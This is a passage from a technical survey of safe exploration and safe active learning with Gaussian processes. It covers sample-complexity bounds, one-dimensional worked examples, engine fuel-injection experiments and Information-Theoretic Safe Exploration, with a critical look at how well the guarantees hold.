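No theorem supports the variant. Under the model, each sample has up to a 2.5% chance of falling below the threshold. Over 40 samples, these chances can add up to 100%, so the test gives no useful guarantee for a whole run. To keep the total below 5%, the learner would have to replace 1.96 with about 3.02, and even that relies on the model being correct. The team also fitted the model to held-out heights from the same volcano, which a learner on new terrain would not have.

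The map isn't guaranteed to become complete either. Zanette and colleagues prove that the unrestricted method eventually measures every grid point infinitely often, even if the model is wrong. The proof assumes that the learner can choose any point, so it fails once the learner has to avoid some of them. Even in the unrestricted case, it doesn't establish how many trials are needed.

The learner can avoid this problem if a good simulator exists. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) used the version of RMILE without the bonus to find how accurate a camera system must be to keep a simulated pendulum upright. It found most of the safe region within 5,000 simulated episodes, whereas testing every point on the 21 by 21 grid took 4.41 million. If each failure did real damage, the learner could no longer choose its tests freely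 and would lose nearly all of this reduction.

### What has a proof

The best result for mapping from one side assumes monotonicity. Losalka and Scarlett prove that M-SafeUCB, which looks for the highest safe dose at every age, returns a map with error at most $\varepsilon$ once the number of trials satisfies

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{32\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Their error measure suits safety problems. Calling an unsafe dose safe counts as an infinite error, while the error for calling a safe dose unsafe depends only on how far the dose is from the limit.

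The proof considers, for each age, the highest dose whose upper confidence bound on harm equals the limit. The confidence band at that dose is at most $2\beta_n\sigma_n$ wide, so the gap between the dose's true harm and the limit is no larger than that. The learner tries the most uncertain of these doses, so the gap at every other age is no larger than the bound for the dose it tries. The sum of the uncertainties over all trials grows only like $\sqrt{n\gamma_n}$, so their average shrinks and the map becomes accurate at every age at once.

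This bound has the same form as the one for LSE, so under monotonicity a safe learner keeps the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. The two constants are not directly comparable, because the proofs treat the noise and the unknown function differently. Safety may still require more trials. Since $\beta_n^2$ contains $\gamma_n$ here, the bound on the safe learner's trials is proportional to $\gamma_n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the best methods without a safety constraint need a number proportional to only $\gamma_n/\varepsilon^2$. Those methods use a few large batches of trials. Losalka and Scarlett point out that a safe learner can't enlarge its region until a batch ends, which may be too seldom to reach the boundary. Nobody knows whether the extra factor of $\gamma_n$ is necessary.

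Without monotonicity, the only proved bounds for safe mapping appear to be for the reachable safe set. SafeOpt has such a bound, and so does the learner of Hübotter and colleagues, which targets every point that might be safe but is not yet certified. As of late 2026, no published result seems to show how many trials a safe learner needs to map the whole safe region, or to give a minimum number that every safe learner needs. More is known about the unrestricted problem, where the learner can query any point. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) defines when an algorithm for that problem is optimal up to constants.

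The difficulty arises only when the level to be mapped is the safety limit itself. Hübotter and colleagues also consider mapping other boundaries within the safe region, such as the doses at which a drug reaches a target effect. If harm stays well below its limit near those doses, the learner can measure on both sides of the boundary.

### A one-dimensional example

The cost of a one-sided approach is easy to calculate on a line. Let the safety margin $f(x) - h$ equal the distance $r$ to the boundary, so the true slope is 1. The learner starts on the safe side and knows only that the slope is at most $L$. At each stop, it measures the margin to within $r/2$. If the average comes out at its true value, the learner can be sure of a margin of $r/2$, which certifies a step of

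$$\frac{r}{2L}.$$

This is the certification rule from SafeOpt, and newer methods still use it, including the one in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025).

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by $q = 1 - 1/(2L)$. The number of trials at a stop is proportional to $1/r^2$, since the accuracy has to improve in step with the distance. If the last stop is at distance $\varepsilon$, the total is at most

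$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,(1 + q^2 + q^4 + \dots) \;=\; \frac{4L^2}{4L-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},$$

in units of the noise variance times a constant that depends on the confidence required.

| Assumed L | Distance covered per step | Steps from r = 1 to r = 0.01 | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 1.3/ε² |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 2.3/ε² |
| 10 | 5% | 90 | 10.3/ε² |
| 100 | 0.5% | 919 | 100/ε² |

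With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and error bars of two standard deviations, reaching $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes about 3,700 trials for $L = 2$ and 16,400 for $L = 10$. The last stop alone takes 1,600 trials. For $L = 2$, the long approach from $r = 1$ to $r = 0.1$ uses only about 1% of the trials, much as a low starting dose added few trials to SafeBAI-Linear.

A learner confined to one side therefore still needs a number of trials that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a multiplier that depends on the assumed $L$. For large $L$ the total is close to $L/\varepsilon^2$, so a learner that overestimates the slope tenfold needs about ten times as many trials as its final measurement alone. Changing the accuracy at each stop saves few trials. When $L$ is large, the best choice is an error of two thirds of the margin, which saves about 16%.

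How much of this is due to safety depends on what else the learner knows. An unrestricted learner that knew $f$ crosses the threshold only once could jump back and forth across the boundary, halving its distance from it each time, and would need about $1.3/\varepsilon^2$ trials whatever the value of $L$. If it knew only $L$, it would have to rule out hidden dips by measuring closely spaced points. Each measurement could certify points in both directions, so for large $L$ it would need about half as many trials as the safe learner to map the safe side, then a similar number to prove that the points on the other side are unsafe. In that case, most of the multiplier comes from the weak assumption, and a safe learner with the same assumption needs few extra trials.

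An overestimated $L$ can also leave the map incomplete. On a grid with 0.01 spacing, a learner that assumes $L = 10$ can't certify the next point once the margin at its current point is below 0.1, even if it knows that margin exactly. With $L = 2$, it could continue until the margin was 0.02. Underestimating $L$ is worse because the learner may step over the boundary; at $L = 0.4$, the first step would be $1.25r$.

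The calculation assumes that the learner reuses no data from earlier stops. With $L = 10$, successive stops are so close together that a Gaussian process would pool much of their data, and a learner that certified points directly from the confidence band could avoid much of the extra sampling. Losalka and Scarlett ran SafeOpt this way in their experiments, using $L$ only to choose expanders, because certifying with too large an $L$ can make the algorithm overcautious.

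The example also depends on the steady slope. Suppose $f$ instead levels off at a margin of $m$ for one unit of distance. The learner then needs $2L/m$ steps to cross, each with a number of trials proportional to $1/m^2$, for a total of $2L/m^3$. With $L = 2$ and $m = 0.1$, this is 4,000, compared with 100 for a single stop. With the Lipschitz rule alone, a margin of order $\varepsilon$ certifies only a distance of order $\varepsilon/L$, so the count is of order $L/\varepsilon^3$. Losalka and Scarlett discuss a similar case and expect a careful method to need only about $L/\varepsilon^2$ trials, but they take the certified distance to be of order $1/L$.

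### Several dimensions and separate regions

In two dimensions the boundary is a curve, and the learner must approach it along its whole length. From a stop at distance $\varepsilon$, the learner can certify points up to $\varepsilon/(2L)$ away, so a boundary of length 1 needs about $L/\varepsilon$ stops. For $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 200 stops, compared with one on the line, and the total number of trials grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$. Each further dimension multiplies the number of stops by about $L/\varepsilon$.

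An unrestricted learner that knows only $L$ faces the same growth. Stronger smoothness assumptions reduce it for both. With the squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, the LSE bound becomes

$$\frac{n}{(\log n)^{d+2}} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At a million trials, an extra dimension then multiplies the requirement by about 14, apart from any change in $C$.

Safety requires additional trials when the route to part of the safe region is narrow. For example, suppose two large safe areas are joined by a corridor 1 unit long and 0.1 wide, with the margin rising at slope 1 from each wall to 0.05 in the middle. If the user wants a map accurate to 0.1, an unrestricted learner can misclassify the whole corridor and still meet the requirement, but a safe learner has to cross it to reach the second area. With $L = 2$, crossing takes 80 steps of $1/0.05^2 = 400$ units of trials each, or 32,000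 units in total, compared with only 230 to approach a boundary to within 0.1 on the line. A safe learner that measures only to within $\varepsilon$, as SafeOpt does, can't enter the corridor at all.

If an unsafe gap separates the two areas, as in the gas-turbine example, a learner that relies on the Lipschitz rule has a permanent error in its map. If the second area contains a point 0.5 above the threshold, the error stays at 0.5 or more no matter how many trials the learner runs. A safe seed in each area would solve the problem, but the user would have to know in advance where the areas are.

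## Safe active learning for engines and other machines

A map of the safe region tells an engineer which settings are safe for a machine, but not how the machine behaves at them. To calibrate an engine, for example, the engineer also has to predict its emissions or fuel pressure at every safe setting. In *safe active learning*, the learner builds a model that makes these predictions, using as few measurements as it can and without damaging the machine. The model has to cover all the safe settings, including clearly inferior ones that a learner searching for the best setting could ignore.

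In 2015, Schreiter and co-authors introduced an approach that later methods followed. Their learner uses a Gaussian process to predict the quantity of interest and a second model to estimate how likely each setting is to be safe. It considers only settings whose estimated probability of being safe exceeds a threshold, tries the one where the Gaussian process is most uncertain, and then updates both models.

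Later methods usually replace the second model, a classifier, with another Gaussian process fitted to a continuous safety measurement $f$, such as temperature or pressure. The estimated probability that a setting $x$ is safe is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_n(x) - h}{\sigma_n(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation. With a predicted margin of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, this is 99.4%. With an uncertainty of 0.3, it is only 95.2%. A common threshold is 0.977, which requires a margin of two standard deviations, so the learner could try the first setting but not the second.

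Schreiter and co-authors prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. They test the method on a classic control problem, in which the learner explores ways to hold up an inverted pendulum.

### Safety per query and safety over the run

A threshold of 0.977 limits the risk of a single query, but in safe sampling the allowed probability of error $\delta$ covers the whole run. If the learner makes 50 independent queries, each safe with probability exactly 0.977, the chance that all are safe is $0.977^{50}$, or about 31%, and on average 1.15 are unsafe.

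Real queries are often close to the threshold, because the settings with the most uncertain predictions tend to be far from the learner's data, where safety is also least certain. But as the model improves, more queries fall well inside the safe region. If only 10 of the 50 are at the threshold and the rest are each safe with probability 0.9999, the chance of no violation rises to 79%.

Real queries are also correlated. If the learner planned all 50 in advance, so close together that they were either all safe or all unsafe, the chance of no violation would be 97.7%. The average number of unsafe queries would still be 1.15, because all 50 would be unsafe in the remaining 2.3% of runs.

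A learner that updates its model after every query gains less from correlation. When it finds that a query was safe, it raises its safety estimates for similar settings, so it can try a riskier one. If the next query again has a 0.977 probability of being safe, it carries a new risk of 2.3%. The chance of no violation is then still 31% even for correlated queries, if each measurement shows clearly whether the query was safe. With noisy measurements, the chance can be higher.

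In *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024) use the threshold of 0.977 and warn that queries the learner selects may be unsafe more often than independent random ones. The selection does no harm if the model is correct, because the learner bases it on data that the estimate already includes. But it can increase the risk if the model is wrong, because settings that look safer than they are have a better chance of passing the test and being tried.

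Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, give a simple way to control the risk of the whole run. If the learner plans $N$ queries, it should allow each one a risk of at most

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{N}.$$

The theorem adds up the individual risks, as in the volcano example, so the total risk is at most $\delta$ however the queries are correlated. It assumes that the safety model's uncertainty estimates are correct.

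For $\delta = 0.05$, the rule gives the following requirements. The last column assumes that the learner reduces its uncertainty only by repeating measurements, so the number of trials grows with the square of the required number of standard deviations.

| Queries in the run | Chance of no violation at 0.977 each | Allowed risk per query for δ = 0.05 | Standard deviations required | Trials to certify the same setting, relative to 0.977 |
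|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 3.54 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 3.8 |

Protecting the whole run therefore doesn't require a very large increase in trials. Even for 1,000 queries, the learner needs less than four times as many trials to certify a given setting as it does with the usual threshold.

### When a whole trajectory must be safe

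An engine's fuel pressure depends on its recent settings as well as its current ones, so the model used by Zimmer and colleagues includes several earlier settings among its inputs. Each query is a short trajectory, such as a ramp from the current setting to a new one. The learner chooses the end of the ramp, and the estimated probability that the whole ramp is safe must exceed $1-\alpha$.

The learner has to check the points of a ramp jointly, because their individual probabilities don't determine the chance that all of them are safe. If each of five points is safe with probability 0.977, the chance that all five are safe is 0.89 if the points are independent, and 0.977 if they are always safe or unsafe together. The Gaussian process models the correlations between points, so the learner can estimate this chance by drawing many random functions from it and finding the fraction that stay above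 the threshold at all five points. This estimate doesn't cover the parts of the ramp between those points.

To judge how informative a ramp would be, the learner uses the determinant of the covariance matrix of its points, which measures their joint uncertainty. Zimmer and colleagues prove that, for ramps in the current safe set, the average determinant after $n$ ramps is at most of order

$$\frac{(\log n)^{d+1}}{n},$$

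where $d$ is the number of model inputs. This doesn't guarantee that the learner explores the whole safe region. The result covers only ramps that the learner may currently try, so it would also hold for a learner that never got far from its starting point. It is also a statement about very long runs. For the seven inputs in their engine experiment, the expression starts to fall only after about 3,000 ramps.

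That experiment used a high-pressure fuel-injection system. The learner controlled the engine speed and an actuation signal, and predicted the pressure in the fuel rail, which was not allowed to exceed 18 MPa. It started with 25 ramps around a safe point an expert had picked, then planned 250 more, with five points each. Over five repetitions, it learned a more accurate model and covered the safe region faster than a learner that picked ramps at random under the same safety check.

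The experiment doesn't test the safety theorem, because it allowed far too much risk. To keep the total risk over 250 ramps below 5%, $\alpha$, the risk allowed for each ramp, would have to be 0.0002. It was 0.5 in the original paper and appears to be 0.8 in the corrected version, which would allow a ramp with an estimated 20% chance of being safe. The team also refitted the model during the run, which the theorem doesn't cover. The system stops a ramp when the pressure exceeds the limit, so a violation need not be a disaster.

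Both learners had to pass the same safety check, so the comparison shows the benefit of choosing informative ramps, not how much the safety check hinders learning. When the team removed the check in a simulated example, both their method and an older one had average violation rates above 40%.

Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, extend safe active learning to systems in which the learner chooses only the starting state and the rest of the path follows from it. The whole path must stay within fixed limits. In a simulation of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, the learner had a good model after only two or three paths. The learner estimates the probability of safety from random samples, as in the work of Zimmer and colleagues, without a proof that it stays safe over the run.

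### Choosing measurements that remain useful

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer's learner picks the safe setting whose measurement would most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole permitted region. This can be more useful than measuring the most uncertain setting, which often lies at the edge of the region, where a measurement gives information about few other settings. If the machine changes over time, the average also covers a future period. The learner can calculate the reduction before measuring because, for a given Gaussian process, the uncertainty after a measurement depends on where the learner measures and not on the result.

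They tested this rule on the same fuel-injection problem, using a formula for the rail pressure instead of a real engine. Their learner picked each new setting individually instead of planning a five-point ramp. Averaged over 100 runs, it reached the same error after 250 steps as the most-uncertain rule did after 1,000, and 99.2% of its points were safe, compared with 97.5% for the most-uncertain rule. If these rates were constant throughout the run, the learner would reach that error with about 2 unsafe points instead of 25.

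In two artificial examples, the safe region changed during the run. In the first, it followed a rapid seasonal cycle. The new rule reached the same median error after 30% of the run as the most-uncertain rule did after 50%, and more than 99.5% of the points were safe with both rules. In the second, the system drifted and the safe region shrank by about half. Only 96.2% to 96.5% of the points were safe, whichever rule the learner used, which is below the threshold of 97.7%.

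Choosing measurements this way can therefore save many trials, but the benefit depends on the problem. When the team removed the seasonal change from the first example, the most-uncertain rule did better. They measured safety in every experiment but did not prove that the method is safe.

### Using data from a related machine

A manufacturer that has already tested one engine may be able to use that data when testing the next. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, fit a joint Gaussian process to data from an older, well-tested machine and a new one. Their main method models each function for the new machine as the older machine's function plus an unknown difference.

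Suppose the older machine has a safety margin of 0.5 at some setting, and the difference between the machines has a standard deviation of 0.2. Two standard deviations are 0.4, which is less than the margin, so the learner can certify the setting as safe on the new machine even if it has never tried anything nearby. This lets it enlarge the safe region faster and reach safe regions that are separated by unsafe settings.

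With data from only one machine and a kernel that depends on distance, such jumps are limited. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimated probability that a distant setting is safe. Let $N$ be the number of measurements, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $c$ the largest covariance between the distant setting and any measured one. For data normalized to mean 0 and variance 1, the bound is

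$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Nc/\sigma^2 - h}{\sqrt{1 - Nc^2/\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Their example has 10 measurements, a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0. With the kernel they fitted and the usual two standard deviations, the learner can't certify any setting more than 0.56 from its data as safe. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, so the learner can't reach it. More measurements would raise the limit, but only to about 0.68 with 60 measurements if the kernel stayed the same.

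In simulations on a two-dimensional test function with two safe regions, the transfer method always found both, while the ordinary method always stayed in the first. On random two-dimensional functions with 100 queries each, the transfer method explored 2.8 regions on average, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary method. These tests favored transfer because the team kept only functions for which each safe region of the new task had a safe counterpart in the old one.

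The most realistic test used recordings from two related engines. The learner had 500 measurements from the first engine and 20 from the second, and it made 200 queries to model the second engine's emissions while limiting its temperature. The transfer method covered the safe region with significantly fewer queries than the ordinary method, but their emissions models were about equally accurate. A more flexible version of the joint model was overconfident about safety at first and wrongly classified more settings as safe.

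Transfer reduces the total number of trials if the older data already exist or a simulator can supply them harmlessly. Otherwise, the 500 measurements on the first engine count toward the total. The safety of the new machine depends on how well the model describes the difference between the two machines. The experiments allowed each safety model a risk of 2.275% per query. Li and colleagues checked the results empirically but did not prove that a whole run is safe.

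The additional data also slow the learner down. Fitting the joint model at the end of the two-engine test took 503 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for a model of the new engine alone. Li and colleagues reduced the joint model's fitting time to 18.5 seconds by fitting the older engine's part once and reusing it.

### Faster safety checks

Expensive equipment and staff stand idle while the learner computes its next query. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) reduces this delay for trajectories. The usual check draws random functions from the safety model and counts the unsafe ones. If the allowed risk is 0.1% and a ramp is exactly at that limit, a sample of 1,000 functions contains only about one unsafe function. To estimate the risk to within about 10% of its value, the learner needs around 100,000 functions,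 and it has to repeat the check for many candidate ramps.

One improvement is to stop drawing samples as soon as a ramp is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Another is to estimate a median, which takes far fewer samples than a rare event. For each random function, the learner finds the point on the ramp where the function falls furthest below the predicted safety margin, as a fraction of that margin. If the fraction reaches 1, the function is unsafe. Let $m$ be the median of these largest fractions, and $s$ the largest ratio of uncertainty to predicted margin on the ramp. If the predicted margin is positive throughout and $m \le 1$, a known inequality for Gaussian processes gives

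$$\Pr(\text{ramp unsafe}) \;\le\; 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-m}{s}\right).$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$, the risk is at most 0.023%, so the ramp passes a limit of 0.1%. The bound is cautious and can reject a safe ramp, so Tebbe and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that accepts a ramp if either the bound or the direct count shows it is safe.

They compared the methods on the fuel-injection problem, giving each the same amount of computing time and an allowed risk of 0.1% per ramp. The figures are averages over 10 runs:

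| Safety check | Ramps completed | Unsafe training points | Model error | Settings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of samples | 12.5 | 1.2 | 11.72 | 50% |
| Early stopping | 94.9 | 6.1 | 11.54 | 56% |
| Hybrid | 134.3 | 10.8 | 10.92 | 62% |

The hybrid method completed almost 11 times as many ramps as the fixed-sample method. Part of this advantage comes from the baseline, because the team set the fixed sample at about 3.3 million functions per check to make it reliable, and a sample of 100,000 would have been much faster. The additional ramps reduced the model error by only 7%.

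The number of unsafe points is more worrying. If each ramp added one training point, about 8% of ramps with the hybrid method and about 10% with the fixed-sample method ended at an unsafe point, although the allowed risk was 0.1%. The proof guarantees that, with high probability, each check gives the right verdict under the Gaussian process model. It doesn't guarantee that the model describes the engine accurately, and these results suggest that it did not.

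### Policies trained on simulated functions

Even with a fast safety check, the learner has to update its models and search for the best query after every measurement. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) moves this work to before the run by training a neural network to explore a large number of artificial functions drawn from Gaussian processes. Training needs no data from the real machine. During the run, the network receives the data so far and the number of queries left, and returns the next query in a single calculation.

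During training, the network scores points for informative measurements and loses points for risky ones. For a query with an estimated probability $p$ of being unsafe, the safety part of the score is

$$-\log\max(0.05,\;p).$$

Reducing the risk from 50% to 5% raises the score by 2.3, but reducing it below 5% doesn't raise the score any further. Without this floor, the network could keep improving its score by choosing ever safer queries, and would explore too little.

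Li and colleagues tested the networks on two artificial functions, two real datasets and a seven-input version of the fuel-injection problem. The networks chose queries 10 to 600 times faster than the other methods. On the fuel-injection problem, they took less than 0.1 seconds per query, while a method already designed to be fast took about 8.4 seconds. The final models were about as accurate as those from ordinary safe active learning, except on the fuel-injection problem and one of the artificial functions, where they were slightly less accurate.

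On every task, more than 95% of the queries were safe, which matches the limit used in training. That limit applies to each query separately. If each query were safe with probability exactly 95%, independently of the others, a run of 50 queries would have no violations only about 8% of the time.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical safety guarantee, but point out that other methods' guarantees usually depend on knowing the right Gaussian-process settings in advance, which is rare in practice. Unlike the network, though, an ordinary learner checks each query against its current safety model, and the user can make that check stricter during the run. The network was also trained on artificial functions whose safe region tends to lie in the middle of the range of settings, so its safety record may not carry over to a machine with a very different safe region.

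## Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration: sampling to learn what is safe

Many of the methods above choose the trial with the most uncertain prediction, but an uncertain prediction doesn't always mean safety is in doubt. Suppose one certified setting has a predicted margin of 5 above the safety limit with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a predicted margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A learner that chooses the most uncertain prediction will measure the first setting, even though it is almost certainly safe, and may learn little about where the limit lies.

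Bottero and colleagues' Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE) chooses samples based on uncertainty about whether points are safe, rather than uncertainty about the value of $f$. The learner measures the certified point from which it expects to learn the most about the safety of a single point, usually one it may not yet try.

### How much a safe trial reveals about another point

For every point $z$, let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if $z$ is safe, meaning that $f(z) \ge h$, and 0 if it is not. The model's probability that $z$ is unsafe is $p = \Phi(-t)$, where

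$$t = \frac{\mu_n(z) - h}{\sigma_n(z)}$$

is the number of posterior standard deviations by which the prediction clears the threshold. The entropy of $\Psi(z)$ measures the learner's doubt:

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It is largest, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when $z$ is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It falls towards zero as the learner becomes sure either way, so the learner has little left to learn about the safety of points that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

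The information that a trial at $x$ gives about $z$ is the expected drop in this entropy, averaged over all the results that the trial might have. That average has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy by a bell-shaped curve:

$$H \approx \ln 2\; e^{-ct^2}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\pi\ln 2} \approx 0.46.$$

The fit is very close. At $t = 2$, the exact entropy is 0.109 and the approximation is 0.110. With it, the expected drop becomes

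$$I(x,z) = \ln 2\left[e^{-ct^2} - \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{1-kv}}\;e^{-ct^2/(1-kv)}\right], \qquad v = \rho^2\,\frac{\sigma_n^2(x)}{\sigma_n^2(x)+\sigma^2},$$

where $k = 1 - 2c \approx 0.08$, $\rho$ is the model's current correlation between $f(x)$ and $f(z)$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The quantity $v$ has a simple meaning: it is the share of the variance at $z$ that one trial at $x$ removes. The information therefore depends only on how doubtful $z$ is and how much the trial would sharpen the prediction there.

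These two considerations pull in opposite directions. Consider a trial at one certified point $x$ near the edge of the safe region, and three uncertified points at increasing distances from it:

| Point z | Chance that z is safe | Current doubt | Share of variance removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 97% | 0.13 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Farther out | 84% | 0.44 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Distant | 54% | 0.69 | 5% | 0.02 |

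The trial would tell the learner a lot about the value of $f$ at the close point, but that point is probably safe anyway. The distant point is very doubtful, but the trial hardly affects the prediction there. The learner gains most from the point in between, so it gives $x$ a score of 0.13. It then chooses the certified point with the highest score:

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x\ \text{certified}}\;\max_{z}\; I(x,z).$$

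The point $z$ can lie inside or outside the certified region. ISE and the level-set method, LSE, both select uncertain points, but LSE measures them directly, while ISE measures a safe point that is informative about the uncertain one.

Because the score uses only the best $z$, a trial that settles whether one point is safe can score higher than a trial that gives slightly less information about each of many points. Bottero and colleagues considered averaging over all $z$, but that integral has no exact formula. They expect the two rules to behave similarly, because a trial that is informative about one point is also informative about its neighbours.

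### No Lipschitz constant, no grid, and an allowance for noise

ISE doesn't need the Lipschitz constant $L$ that SafeOpt and StageOpt rely on. It certifies points as safe directly from the Gaussian-process band, and the information score replaces the list of expanders. Only the kernel describes how quickly safety can change, so a wrong kernel causes more harm.

ISE doesn't need a grid because its score is a smooth function of $x$ and $z$, so the learner can search for a high score by gradient ascent from several starting points. The comparison with StageOpt required a two-dimensional grid with 700 steps each way, or 490,000 points. In five dimensions, the same resolution would take about 170 trillion points. But ISE searches over $x$ and $z$ together, which doubles the number of dimensions, and gradient ascent may stop at a score that is not the highest.

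The noise variance appears in $v$, so ISE chooses the less noisy trial when other things are equal. Suppose two certified points have the same uncertainty, $\sigma_n^2(x) = 0.1$, and the same correlation of 0.9 with a point $z$ that has a 50% chance of being safe. If the noise variance is 0.05 at the first point and 0.5 at the second, a trial at the first gives 0.21 units of information and a trial at the second gives 0.045. A rule that picks the largest $\sigma_n(x)$ ranks the two points equally. The learner has to know the noise level at each point to use this advantage.

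### What the 2022 theorem guarantees

With the full confidence band, ISE has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. The theorem concerns exploration. It assumes that from some trial $\hat n$ onwards the certified region gains no new points, and that within this region the predicted margin $|\mu_n(x) - h|$ never exceeds a bound $M$. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $N_\varepsilon$ such that

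$$\sigma_n^2(x) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every certified } x \text{ and every } n \ge \hat n + N_\varepsilon.$$

So if the safe region stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes. This rules out a learner that stops expanding because it is still uncertain about a certified area where knowing more would let it certify new points. The theorem doesn't establish that the region ever stops growing, how large $\hat n$ is, or that the final region contains every point the learner could have reached. The theorems for SafeOpt and StageOpt do cover the whole reachable set, as defined by the Lipschitz constant.

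The number $N_\varepsilon$ is the smallest $N$ that satisfies

$$\frac{N}{\gamma_N} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{\,cM^2/\varepsilon}}{\sigma^2\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})\left[1-\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2c\varepsilon}}\right]},$$

with the same $c \approx 0.46$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a variance, so a standard deviation of 0.1 means $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The guaranteed number of trials is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, whereas the bounds for the other Gaussian-process methods grow roughly like a power of the accuracy.

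The table below uses $M = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\gamma_N$ fixed at 10, as in the SafeOpt example. The last column shows what the same proof technique gives for a learner that always measures the most uncertain certified point.

| Target variance ε | Standard deviation | Trials guaranteed to suffice for ISE | Same guarantee for the most-uncertain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 31,000 | 43 |
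| 0.05 | 0.22 | 3.7 million | 87 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 5 trillion | 217 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 7 × 10²² | 433 |

Even these figures are optimistic for ISE, because they treat $M$ as fixed. Bottero and colleagues show only that the prediction stays below $2\beta_n$ with high probability, and $\beta_n$ grows during the run.

The exponential comes from certified points that are far from the threshold. In the proof, the chosen trial must give at least as much information as a trial at the most uncertain certified point would give about that point's own safety. If the predicted margin there is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the prediction is ten standard deviations from the threshold. The remaining uncertainty about the point's safety is then below $10^{-20}$, so ISE would gain almost nothing by measuring it.

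This probably reflects the rule itself rather than a loose proof. In a continuous domain, some point near the boundary always has even odds of being safe. When $v$ is small, a trial gives about $v/\pi$ units of information about that point, and $v$ falls roughly like $1/n$ after $n$ nearby trials. After a million trials, another trial near the boundary would still give about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ units, far more than one at the point ten standard deviations clear. The learner would therefore stay near the boundary in any run of realistic length.

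This neglect does no harm to a safety map and even saves trials, because the neglected points are almost certainly safe. A learner interested only in safety doesn't need to meet the theorem's target, so the method can perform well despite such a poor bound. The neglect would be a serious drawback for an engineer who also wants to predict an engine's emissions at every safe setting.

### Experiments on the safe region

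The first experiment used 100 random functions on a two-dimensional square, drawn from the same Gaussian process that the learner used as its model. Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, run with Lipschitz constants $L = 0$, 1, 5 and 10, using 100 trials per function. They let StageOpt certify points directly from the band, so $L$ affected only its choice of expanders. ISE certified at least as much of the square as the best version of StageOpt, whose results depended heavily on $L$. A simpler existing method did about as well as ISE. It counts a point as an expander if a result at the upper edge of its band would enlarge the certified region, so it doesn't need $L$ either. ISE may therefore benefit more from dropping the Lipschitz constant than from measuring information.

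The function $f(x) = e^{-x} + 0.05$, with the threshold at zero, shows how StageOpt can fail whether $L$ is too low or too high. The function's margin is large for negative $x$ and shrinks towards 0.05 as $x$ increases. If $L$ is too low, StageOpt counts almost every point as an expander and wastes trials on the left, where points are clearly safe. If $L$ is too high, it has no expanders left once the predictions on the right approach the threshold. ISE kept sampling at the boundary, although progress there is slow for any method. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.05, a learner that sampled only one point would need about 80 trials to certify a margin of 0.05 at two standard deviations.

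Two tests used simulated controllers. In the first, ISE looked for settings of two parameters that kept a pendulum upright without letting it swing faster than 0.5 radians per second. In the run shown, it certified the full safe region after 50 trials. In the second, the controller had three parameters and had to keep a pole on a moving cart from tilting too far. ISE and StageOpt both certified the full safe region in about the same number of trials.

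Bottero and colleagues also tested functions of nine and ten variables, restricting each search to a randomly chosen line. The noise variance was 0.05 in one half of the domain and 0.5 in the other. Over 70 runs, ISE found better safe points than the StageOpt-style methods for the same number of trials, because those methods ignored the difference in noise and got stuck closer to the seed. The problem suits ISE especially well because the function has an equally high peak in each half, so a learner loses nothing by concentrating on the less noisy half.

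The function in that test and $e^{-x} + 0.05$ are both positive everywhere, so no trial could have been unsafe. Both tests therefore measure only how fast a learner certifies points as safe.

All the experiments used a fixed band of two standard deviations, which limits the risk of each query but not of the whole run. On the random functions, where the model was correct, about 4 in 10,000 of ISE's trials were unsafe, compared with 1 to 5 in 10,000 for the versions of StageOpt. On the cart and pole, 5.5% of ISE's trials were unsafe, compared with 5.0% of StageOpt's. Under a correct model, a certified point has at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. The model therefore probably fit this system poorly, and choosing more informative trials does not protect against a poor fit.

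### Adding the search for the best point

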